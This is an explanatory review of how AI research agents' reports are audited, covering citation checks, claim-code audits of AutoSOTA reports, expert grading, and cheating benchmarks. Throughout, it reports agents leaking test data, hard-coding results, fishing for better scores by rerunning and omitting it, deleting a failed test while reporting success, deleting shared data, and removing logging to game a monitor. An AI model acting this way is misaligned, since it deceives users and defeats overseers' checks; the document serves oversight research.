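A report can pass every citation check and still mislead its readers. Suppose the facilities manager's agent correctly copies and cites the figures for heating use per square metre from all forty energy audits, then takes a simple average. A small nursery then counts as much as a large secondary school, so the result is wrong if the manager wanted the average for all the floor space in the town's schools. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of work by asking agents to derive answers in several steps and reconcile conflicting sources.

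The report could also leave out a later audit showing that a new boiler had halved one school's heating use. Citation checks start from the sentences in the report, so they cannot find evidence the agent left out. The citations in a one-sided answer may all be accurate, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that research agents often gave such answers to questions on which people disagree.

Weak sources can also pass citation checks. A 2009 audit may support a sentence but be useless as a guide to the building today. Huang and colleagues note that papers cited in scientific reports may likewise be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the valid citations from one research agent, InternAgent-1.5, were to papers in unrelated fields. A check that only confirmed the papers existed would have accepted them.

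In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to judge these wider qualities directly. They collected 360 reports from nine systems, including a version of ChatGPT's research mode that uses GPT-6, and scored them on 1,099 criteria covering the use of evidence, reasoning, synthesis, readability and how fully each report answered the question. Their automated judge agreed with people about which report was better, or that the two were tied, in 69 of 80 comparisons. That is good agreement, but the better of two reports may still be wrong.

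Citations are also little help in checking figures that the agent computed itself. The reader needs the code and a record of how it ran. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83% of 24 research systems had published their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Whether a second model can do the checking

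Models can usually make sure that the sources they cite exist and that the links work, provided they have a tool to look things up. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, from as much as 16% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, used the same program but kept proposing addresses already flagged as bad. The program could not determine whether 10% to 20% of links worked, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access.

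Simply asking a model whether a reference is real works badly. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models classified 100 references as valid or invalid and averaged 38% accuracy even with online search, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. *CiteCheck* (2026) uses a more reliable method, which retrieves the closest matching publication and then has a model compare its record with the reference. This catches invented references very well, but it is less good at catching small errors in the details.

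Checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for is harder. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a wrong page because it was about the right subject. Some of the altered pages may have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

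The models that caught more errors tended to raise more false alarms. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but rejected 35% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and rejected only 4% of the correct citations. In the report with 50 citations and 2.5 expected errors, GPT-4o would catch about 1.5 errors and wrongly flag 17 correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about one error and wrongly flag two correct citations. With either model, a reader who checked only the flagged citations would miss at least one error on average.

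Adding more models does not necessarily make the check reliable. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three models rated the same 132 references and agreed with a kappa of only 0.24. Even when two models agree, they may be applying a standard that people would reject, as Jeong's comparison with human readers suggests.

A second model helps more when it gives a person evidence to judge. Huang and colleagues hid test claims with known answers among claims that specialists were checking in their own fields. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. After four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable models, they judged 90.9% correctly, although part of that gain may have come from checking the same claims more than once.

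For a report built from local files, the user can ask the second model to copy out the exact passage that supports each citation. A text search will show whether the passage is in the file, and the user can then compare it with the sentence in the report. The user should still read the lines around it, because a passage can lose its meaning out of context. Hirsch and colleagues found this problem in 4% to 6% of the extracts that two of their research systems copied from web pages.

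## Ninety-six agent-written research reports checked against their code

Checking the figures that an agent computed itself requires comparing the report with the code. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for 96 agent-written research reports. They found a problem in the code behind 28 of the reports. Only 25 had code that both matched the report and reproduced the reported result on a second run.

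Shen and colleagues introduced claim-code consistency to audits of this kind, and tested it by both reading the code and running it. They also built ReAgent, a program that tries to do the same audit automatically.

### AutoSOTA and its rules

All 96 reports came from AutoSOTA, a system led from Tsinghua University that tries to improve on published AI methods. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes eight agents that together download a paper's public code, get it to run and measure its score on the paper's main test. Then they repeatedly change the code, rerun the test and keep the best version, which takes about five hours per paper. The agents found a bug in the code for FR-Spec, a method for making language models produce text faster. Fixing it and improving a few other steps raised the speed from 675 to 765 tokens per second.

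Each report is narrower than a full scientific paper. It describes what the agents changed in someone else's method and how much the score improved. This is fairly similar to an office worker's agent writing scripts, running them and reporting a number.

An agent can raise its score without improving the method, for example by rewriting the scoring script or training on the test questions. In early experiments, Li and colleagues saw such shortcuts more often than they had expected, so they gave the agents strict rules against changing the scoring script, typing in predictions by hand or using test data in training. But these rules are only instructions, and the agents check their own ideas against them.

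In the first trial, Li and colleagues accepted an improvement for 105 of 125 papers. They describe the other 20 once as runs that found nothing better and once as runs in which the supervising agent missed possible rule violations.

The public collection later grew to 188 repositories, which are folders meant to hold a report, its code and its results. Tsinghua FIB Lab's *AutoSota* (2026), the project's public page, lists a paper only if the project's records mark the improvement as successful. If that policy still applied to the later additions, Shen and colleagues audited only work marked as successful in AutoSOTA's own records.

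### Why 92 repositories dropped out

Shen and colleagues first checked whether each of the 188 repositories contained enough to audit. Three had no report, ten had no source code, and another 79 depended on a dataset or trained model file that was unavailable. The team classed these 92 as unverifiable rather than inconsistent.

The published rates therefore describe only the 96 that remained, of which 28 (29%) had a problem. For the whole collection, the share could be anywhere from 15%, if all 92 excluded repositories were sound, to 64%, if all were flawed. Shen and colleagues warn that their filter may have introduced a bias, and there is no good way to tell in which direction. A dataset may be missing because the repository was published carelessly, or just because the dataset's owner does not allow copies.

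A reader who wants a report that can be checked would count the excluded reports as failures too. By that standard, 25 of 188 reports (13%) passed.

### The kinds of mismatch

To find mismatches in the code, three Claude models separately went through each repository and listed possible problems. Three of the researchers then checked every listed item against the code, settled disagreements by discussion, and looked again at repositories where nothing had turned up. One repository can appear in several rows of this table.

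| Kind of problem | What is wrong in the code | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Different method | The method runs, but its main steps differ substantially from the description | 10 |
| Leaked test data | Test examples or their answers influence training, tuning or the choice of random seed | 7 |
| Invented settings | The settings in the report are absent from the code or fixed at arbitrary values | 4 |
| Missing method | The code contains no version of something the report describes | 4 |
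| Dummy method | The method is in the code, but the program bypasses it or never calls it | 1 |
| Hard-coded results | The script contains the reported figure as typed text and does not compute it | 1 |
| Substituted data | The code uses artificial data or a small subset in place of the named dataset | 0 |
| Other | Software the code needs is missing, settings are undocumented, or passwords are exposed | 6 |

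A test is supposed to measure how a method performs on new examples, but a model with access to leaked test data can score well and still fail on them. AutoSOTA's rules explicitly forbid leaking test data, yet it was the second most common problem.

The total of 28 is slightly too high as a count of reports that disagree with their code. The first seven rows add up to 27, so at least one of the 28 repositories must have been counted only for an "other" problem, such as an exposed password, which doesn't contradict the report. The last row has six entries, so between 22 and 27 repositories have a real mismatch.

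Only one repository had a hard-coded result. Shen and colleagues think the agents tended to change the code to improve performance and then didn't document the changes accurately.

Hard-coding seems more common in some other work. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published social science results, and a small model searched their scripts for results that no calculation had produced. It classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean. The runs with hard-coded numbers got somewhat worse grades for their reproductions on average.

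### Eight results that reproduced from mismatched code

Shen and colleagues also ran the experiments again. In 33 of the 96 repositories, this gave the reported result. Combining that figure with the code reading gives four groups:

| | Result reproduced | Result not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem found in the code | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Problem found in the code | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

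The eight repositories in the second row would pass any audit that only reran the code, because rerunning checks the code against the reported number but not against the report's description of the method. A script with a typed-in figure will print the same figure every time, a model trained on the test answers will get the same inflated score, and code that uses a different method from the one in the report will produce the same result as before.

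One audited report, on a standard test for methods that estimate the effect of a treatment on each person, credited a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 partly to an extra input, each person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment. The code that produced the score used a different technique, an S-learner, which predicts outcomes with a single model that takes the treatment as one of its inputs. Shen and colleagues do not identify this repository as one of the eight, but it has the same kind of fault. A researcher who added the treatment probabilities to a new project, hoping for a 16% reduction in error, would be relying on something that had never been tested.

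*Beyond Execution* (2026) calls such cases "methodological hallucinations." The code runs and produces valid-looking files, but the experiment silently departs from its stated design. Examples include simplified methods and unfinished experiments.

In the table, 24% of the 33 repositories that reproduced their results had a problem in the code, compared with 32% of the 63 that did not. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. So reproducing a number is good evidence that the code produces it, but very weak evidence that the report describes the code correctly.

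The 43 repositories in the top row with sound code but no reproduced result are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues attribute most failed runs to practical obstacles, such as broken scoring scripts and missing files. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and its code matched the description. ReAgent could run only the scoring step and got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page saved under the model's name, so the full experiment could not start. This faulty upload doesn't show whether 32.24 was right.

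Obstacles of this kind may not explain all 63 cases. ReAgent completed experiments in 73 of the repositories, so in at least 40 of the 63, experiments ran but did not confirm the reported result. The paper does not separate results that were clearly worse from runs that lacked some component.

### How ReAgent audits a report

Reading 96 repositories by hand is slow, and ReAgent is meant to do most of that work. It starts with the report, and for every claim it fills in a structured record of the method, dataset, settings, measure, reported result and where the claim appears.

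ReAgent then looks for the code behind each claim. It first reads the introductory notes, configuration files and main scripts to learn how the program starts, then reads the parts relevant to the claims. It links each claim to particular modules, settings and calculations. A Review Agent checks these links and flags claims that have no matching code or whose stated settings differ from those in the code. For claims that can be tested only by running the code, ReAgent records what to run, what the run requires and what output to expect.

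A second agent, the Reproduce Agent, installs the software, fetches the data and runs the experiments. It may correct a file path or fix a similar small incompatibility, but it may not change the method, since it would then be testing its own code. ReAgent logs the commands, settings and outputs with timestamps. After each round, the Review Agent decides whether there is enough evidence or the Reproduce Agent should try another approach, until the budget runs out.

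Each tested claim then gets one of four labels: matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. "Blocked" covers cases like the missing image model. For scoring, Shen and colleagues count only "matched" as support for the claim.

The procedure would find two faults in the facilities manager's report on heating use. The report claims that a script extracted all forty figures, but reading the code would show that four were typed into `extract.py` as constants. Running the scripts again would show that the average of 143 was outdated, if the report still gave it.

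### Comparison with Codex and a static audit

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with two other auditors, Codex and Static-Audit. Codex received the same files, task description and computing environment as ReAgent. Static-Audit only reads code. The team adapted it from a tool by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah that looks for problems such as data leakage and misuse of benchmarks. All three auditors used GPT-5.4, so the differences between them come from the procedure around the model.

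The paper gives accuracy and recall for the code reading, and the counts can be calculated from these. Recall is the share of flawed repositories that an auditor catches. ReAgent's was 82.14%, or 23 of 28. Its accuracy was 78.13%, or 75 correct verdicts out of 96. Since 23 of those verdicts were on flawed repositories, the other 52 were on sound ones. There were 68 sound repositories, so ReAgent wrongly flagged 16. The same calculation works for the other two auditors.

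| Auditor | Flawed repositories caught, of 28 | False alarms, of 68 | Share of alarms that were right | Correct verdicts, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% | 75 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% | 40 |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 30% | 30 |
| Calling every repository sound | 0 | 0 | none raised | 68 |

Static-Audit caught every flawed repository because it flagged 94 of the 96. Codex was more selective, but it flagged 68% of the flawed repositories and 69% of the sound ones, so its verdicts would not have helped a user tell them apart. That is a poor result for asking a general coding agent whether the report matches the code, which many people would try first.

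ReAgent did much better. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 71% for calling every repository sound, but its verdicts are more useful than that small gap suggests. Of the repositories it flagged, 59% had a problem, compared with 9% of those it cleared (5 of 57). A person with limited time could read only the 39 flagged repositories and find 23 of the 28 flawed ones. By reading the code, ReAgent also caught seven of the eight flawed repositories whose results had reproduced.

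On the reruns, ReAgent agreed with the researchers' verdict for 87 of the 96 repositories and Codex for 76. One of Codex's errors concerned a claim that the score of a detector of unusual event sequences had risen from 99.31 to 99.42. ReAgent ran the official test and got 99.42. Codex ran a simplified version to save computing time and concluded that the improvement could not be verified. An auditing agent can therefore depart from the stated method in the same way as the agents it checks.

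ReAgent got both the code reading and the rerun right for 68 repositories, compared with 34 for Codex. Even so, ReAgent got at least one of them wrong for more than a quarter of the repositories.

These scores depend on the judgment of the researchers who built ReAgent, because they also decided what counted as a flaw. They started from lists that language models had drawn up, so they could have missed flaws that the models overlooked, even after a second look.

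Some of the false alarms may also have been justified. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model audited code for scientific problems with numerical tests written by scientists. The researchers read 20 of its alarms on code that passed the tests. Some identified real differences between the code and the instructions. Others came from instructions that contradicted themselves, or from tests too weak to tell outputs apart. The researchers did not establish which alarms identified real defects.

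An automated audit can be more precise if it has a narrower task. *FabScore* takes the numerical results and figure labels from a paper, and a coding agent checks each one by reading and running the code. Human reviewers confirmed 98.6% of the fabrications it flagged, but that figure does not measure how many it missed. It is also usually easier to check whether a number came from the code than whether an algorithm matches its written description.

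### Other agents, other rates

AutoSOTA was the only platform Shen and colleagues could find that releases reports and code together on a large scale. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to other agents or to human researchers. They did not audit any human-written papers, so the 29% isn't evidence that agents are worse than people.

Other studies suggest that the rate varies widely with the agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer science papers each, from the first idea to the finished text. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code and logs, looking for numbers that differed from the saved results and for methods or settings that differed from the code. They found such mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% of those by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% of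 those by Kimi Code with K2.5. Claude Code sometimes invented results after an experiment had failed. Kimi Code also reported comparisons with other methods that it had never run.

These agents had far more freedom than AutoSOTA's, which started from working code and a published score. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Codex's rate was low partly because it planned about half as many experiments as the others, and many of its papers were small pilot studies. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

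The finished text showed few signs of the mismatches. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average score of 5.45 out of 10 and Codex's 4.93. When other AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 and Codex's by 0.42, which almost closed the gap between them. Because the reviewers also differed, access to the code and logs may not explain the whole drop.

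Rates also depend on whether researchers count papers or claims. *FabScore* examined 144 papers from several systems and classed 21.2% of the claims as fabricated, but more than 70% of the AI-written conference submissions contained at least one fabrication. The two figures are compatible. If each claim independently had a 21.2% chance of being fabricated, a paper with six claims would have a 76% chance of containing at least one fabrication.

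### Releasing code and releasing a repeatable run

An outsider can do this kind of checking only with the right files. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution traces. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and the same seed on the same set-up normally gives the same choices. An execution trace is a record of what the program did. Without either, a slightly different score on a second run could be due to an error or to chance.

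The gap remains without the survey's few systems that work in chemistry and similar fields. Of the 19 that do AI research, eight (42%) released seeds or traces. Of all 24 systems, 17 released the prompts they gave their models, and 16 disclosed how they had chosen which results to report. For the eight that did not disclose this, a reader cannot tell whether a result is typical or the best of many attempts.

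These are rates of release, and the survey did not test whether the released code runs. In the AutoSOTA audit, only ten of the 188 repositories lacked source code, but 79 others lacked data or a model that the code needed to run. An agent could save an outsider much of this trouble by recording where each result came from as it works, as one astrophysics pipeline does.

### Consistent reports that are still wrong

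Shen and colleagues state that ReAgent does not check whether a method is scientifically valid. A report can describe its code perfectly and still support a bad conclusion if the assumptions are false or the experiment is badly designed.

In one example from AutoSOTA's own descriptions, the agents raised the score by 28% for a paper about weak and strong language models working together. Tsinghua FIB Lab notes on its page that the program knew the correct answer when it chose among four candidates. The score is therefore an upper bound that nobody could reach in real use, where the correct answer is unknown. A report that included this note would be consistent with its code, but the 28% would still not be a fair measure of improvement.

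In another case, the agents improved a program that plans delivery routes. Its routes had been 0.914% longer than the reference solution, and the agents cut this to 0.444%. Li and colleagues present this as a 51.4% improvement and disclose that the time needed rose from about 3.7 seconds to 103 seconds. The slower version may suit a company that plans its routes overnight, but the older one could be better for a company that has to replan while its drivers are on the road.

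Repeated testing can also raise a score by luck. AutoSOTA scores each new version and keeps the best. If twelve versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of them will score about 0.16 points above its true level on average. The detector of unusual event sequences gained 0.11 points over twelve rounds. ReAgent confirmed that the detector's code scores 99.42, but only a test on new data could show whether the detector had improved.

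## When experts and testers examined agents' research

Judging whether a report's conclusion follows from its evidence requires knowing the subject well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. An author of each paper then graded the agent's work. The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided, but the graders rejected both results.

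### Two unpublished questions

The agents could not have looked up the original findings or learned them in training, because the findings were not on the web. The first question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second, from a team at the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. Such models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the changes are harmless.

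Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 of model usage and rented GPUs, the chips that train AI models. It had five days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues later extended the limit to six days, repaired a fault in the harness and asked the agents to make their papers more readable.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines, and sent drafts to online reviewing tools. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. These papers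 would probably have done better than many of the AutoSOTA reports if their claims had been checked against their code.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, David Africa gave the personality paper a 2 ("reject") and Viet Nguyen gave the alarm paper a 1 ("strong reject").

Africa objected that the agent had picked its five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) by hand, without a principled reason. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a high count might show only that the model had learned the vocabulary.

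In the alarm paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent recommended a different alarm, which Nguyen considered a copy of published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data. Nguyen also noticed that the main text and an appendix described two completely different statistical tests for the same alarm. Still, Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

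According to the logs, both agents settled too early. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The second considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

A separate helper agent reviewed the drafts as a conference referee would, seeing only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later raised, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the lead agents gave both similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the studies, as the fatal faults required. A second model can therefore find a serious problem without the problem being fixed. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether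 the reviewing agent recognises good work or rejects everything.

### What two rejections can prove

Two rejected papers are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators how likely an agent was to earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median answer was 30%. If that was right, and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even if agents succeeded 75% of the time, both papers would fail about 6% of the time.

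The graders may also have been biased. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That is a reason to be disappointed, but not necessarily a flaw in the research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

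Anonymous reviewers would have avoided some of these biases, but they are unreliable too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An anonymous reviewer with a few hours might also have missed that the alarm was largely an existing method, which Nguyen recognised from working in the field.

The reasons for the rejections are much stronger evidence than their number. Readers can see that a few failed signals don't prove that every signal will fail, even if they doubt Nguyen's impartiality. The reviewing agent, which had no rival paper to defend, made the same objection.

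Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its chosen method properly. It found a dataset with real changes, but it too contributed nothing new. The problem was therefore not limited to one model or harness.

Agents do much better when a test can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8. Their agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in other models, and could score each attempt on public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence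 would answer the question, and they failed to do this well.

### Epoch AI's test of a new training method

An agent can use a score to guide its work, but it can also inflate the score. The research group Epoch AI saw both when it asked agents to invent a way to train a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

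GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and had to beat a strong existing method without internet access. Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's gain over that existing method. For example, if SDPO raised a score by 10 points and an agent's method raised it by 1.5, the agent would have achieved 15%.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains outside the task, the figure was 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

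The agents' own write-ups gave a better impression of their research. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes give a useless method a better score. The same effect can make the best of AutoSOTA's many versions look better than it is. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them at all.

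Both write-ups also described the new techniques in detail, although the techniques helped little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that these descriptions weren't directly untrue but left out that the techniques were unhelpful, already known, or both. A reader checking sentence by sentence could therefore accept much of the text. Readers also need to know how many runs the agent made, which ones it left out, and what other people had already published.

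Newer models came out before Epoch finished its account, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't cite SDPO or any other earlier work as its basis, though it had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several poor experiments. It presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Neither model matched the original method, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper.

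These later scores measure how well a model can carry out an idea it has already seen, so they can't be compared directly with Sol's 15%, but they do suggest that having the idea is only part of the difficulty. All the percentages depend on a single human method, and an easier or harder one could have given quite different figures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65% on Epoch's regular work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards Epoch applies to its staff.

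### Why an agent's closing message can be wrong

An agent usually ends a task with a message about what it has done, and a busy user may read nothing else. The model generates this message from its context, like all its other text. The harness does not normally compare the message with the files before showing it.

The context may contain a plan that the agent never finished, the output of a script that it later changed, or a compacted summary that omits a failure. In the school energy audits example, the context would hold both the outdated average and the corrected one, and the model could repeat either. A statement that all the tests pass is reliable only if the agent ran them after its last change and reported the result correctly. The closing message may be accurate, but confirming that requires checking the folder.

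Agents sometimes leave correct information out of their messages to the user even when it is in their context. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent, assigned to update a set of software tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert and noted the deletion in its reasoning. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick.

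OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that family of models, describes a similar case in research. GPT-5.6 Sol changed an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. OpenAI's monitoring system, which judges the model's written reasoning, concluded that the model knew this was false. When challenged, the model found that the script assigned the expected answer instead of computing it from the integral named in the draft. As with the hard-coded result in the AutoSOTA audit, only someone who read the code could find the problem.

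OpenAI also estimated how common false claims of finished work are in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. Sol made such claims about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in a similar simulation.

That improvement is uncertain, because OpenAI tested many kinds of behaviour without correcting for the number of comparisons and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive on each. It also applies only to chats. In agents' coding work inside OpenAI, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take serious actions that users would strongly object to, including deleting data. OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. The company says such behaviour remains rare, but advises users to supervise coding agents, particularly on long tasks.

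A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning will miss some false claims. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose the problem, but its final reply presented unverified work as complete.

Checking the files is safer. If an agent says it has covered all forty audits, for example, the facilities manager can count the rows in `heating.csv`.

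### Cheating rates for different models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published this score for 20 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the program that scores the agent, reaching the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The scenarios span 11 simulated working environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

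| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model matters, since the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences are much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. Newer versions can also differ a lot from older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

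Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on them. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, according to Faisal.

An agent that rarely cheats can still do poor research. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the two papers that Africa and Nguyen rejected, and a test for cheating would not have detected the circular measure or the unsupported conclusion. Experts can find such faults, but they need days to review one long paper, so they can examine only a few. Gray Swan can run the same scenarios on every new model, but those scenarios cover only the kinds of misconduct it anticipated.

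An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a model's weakness in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A user whose work resembled that one scenario would see the agent cheat constantly.

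## An astrophysics pipeline that records where each result came from

The auditors of AutoSOTA started work after its agents had finished, and nearly half of the repositories lacked something the auditors needed. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026), published in November, describes a system that records the source of each number as the agents work and sends a report back if any of its numbers has no accepted source. Fang Zhou of Washington University in St. Louis built the system.

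The auto_research pipeline analyses data from IXPE, a space telescope that measures X-ray polarization, which is how strongly the waves favour one direction of vibration. Astronomers use these measurements to study the hot gas around black holes.

### The agents and their toolkit

A scientist sends a request to an agent called the reviewer. The reviewer gives reading tasks to librarian agents and analysis tasks to two analyst agents, which use models from different companies. The analysts are meant to work separately and then debate their results. A lead agent settles the disagreements, and the reviewer compares the result with the literature and accepts it or asks for more work. The analysts don't always check each other, however. In one of the four analyses Zhou reports, one analyst computed everything and the other only redrew the plots.

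The analysts take their results from a shared toolkit of tested functions. When an agent writes a new script for every task, such as `extract.py` in the energy audits example, the user has new code to check each time. A toolkit function needs checking only once, and a person can run it without the agents. The functions also settle some choices that are easy to get wrong, such as which calibration files suit the date of an observation.

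### Which numbers a report may contain

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains that the widely used PROV standard divides a provenance record into data, the processes that used or made the data, and the people or programs responsible. In auto_research, the record for each output lists the tool, the data and any earlier outputs used to produce it.

The reviewer, librarians and analysts can finish a task only by submitting a report to a program called the validator. The validator accepts a number only if it appears in the cited output of a toolkit function or in the scientist's request, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. It doesn't check the paper for the number, because text extracted from PDFs is unreliable. Numbers from shell commands, web pages or failed runs don't count. The validator also checks that each cited output still matches its hash, a short code computed from a file's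 contents that changes when the file does.

### Why the agents cannot change the checks

These rules would offer little protection if the agents could edit them. Zhou cites an earlier experiment in which researchers scored a self-modifying agent on how rarely its model faked tool calls. The agent removed the logging that exposed the fakes, so it got a perfect score while continuing to fake tool calls.

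The code that runs the agents and checks their reports is therefore in a separate repository. The agents have no tool for writing to it, and an operating-system sandbox blocks access by any other route. The toolkit is in a second repository with two branches, or parallel versions. The running pipeline can add a tool to the working branch after checks, but it cannot change the trusted branch. Only a person can promote a tool to the trusted branch. The agents may use a new tool before it is promoted, so a reported number can come from code that no person has read.

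### How a new tool gets in

When a tool is missing, the lead writes a brief and a coding agent writes the tool. A set of automatic checks, called the gate, then runs the tool's tests twice and requires the same outcome both times. A scientific tool must also give matching results in two runs on real data. The gate searches the code's comments and text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "fake data" and "for now", and rejects placeholder functions.

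A model from a different company than the coder's then reviews the code. *CrossAudit* (2026), which similarly combines scripted checks with outside review, argues that models from one company may share blind spots. By default, the coder can submit five times before the attempt fails.

Zhou tested these checks by planting 65 defects in copies of the toolkit, along with 69 changes that contained no planted defect.

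| Change | Number | Stopped by the gate | Stopped by the reviewing model | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong results | 19 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
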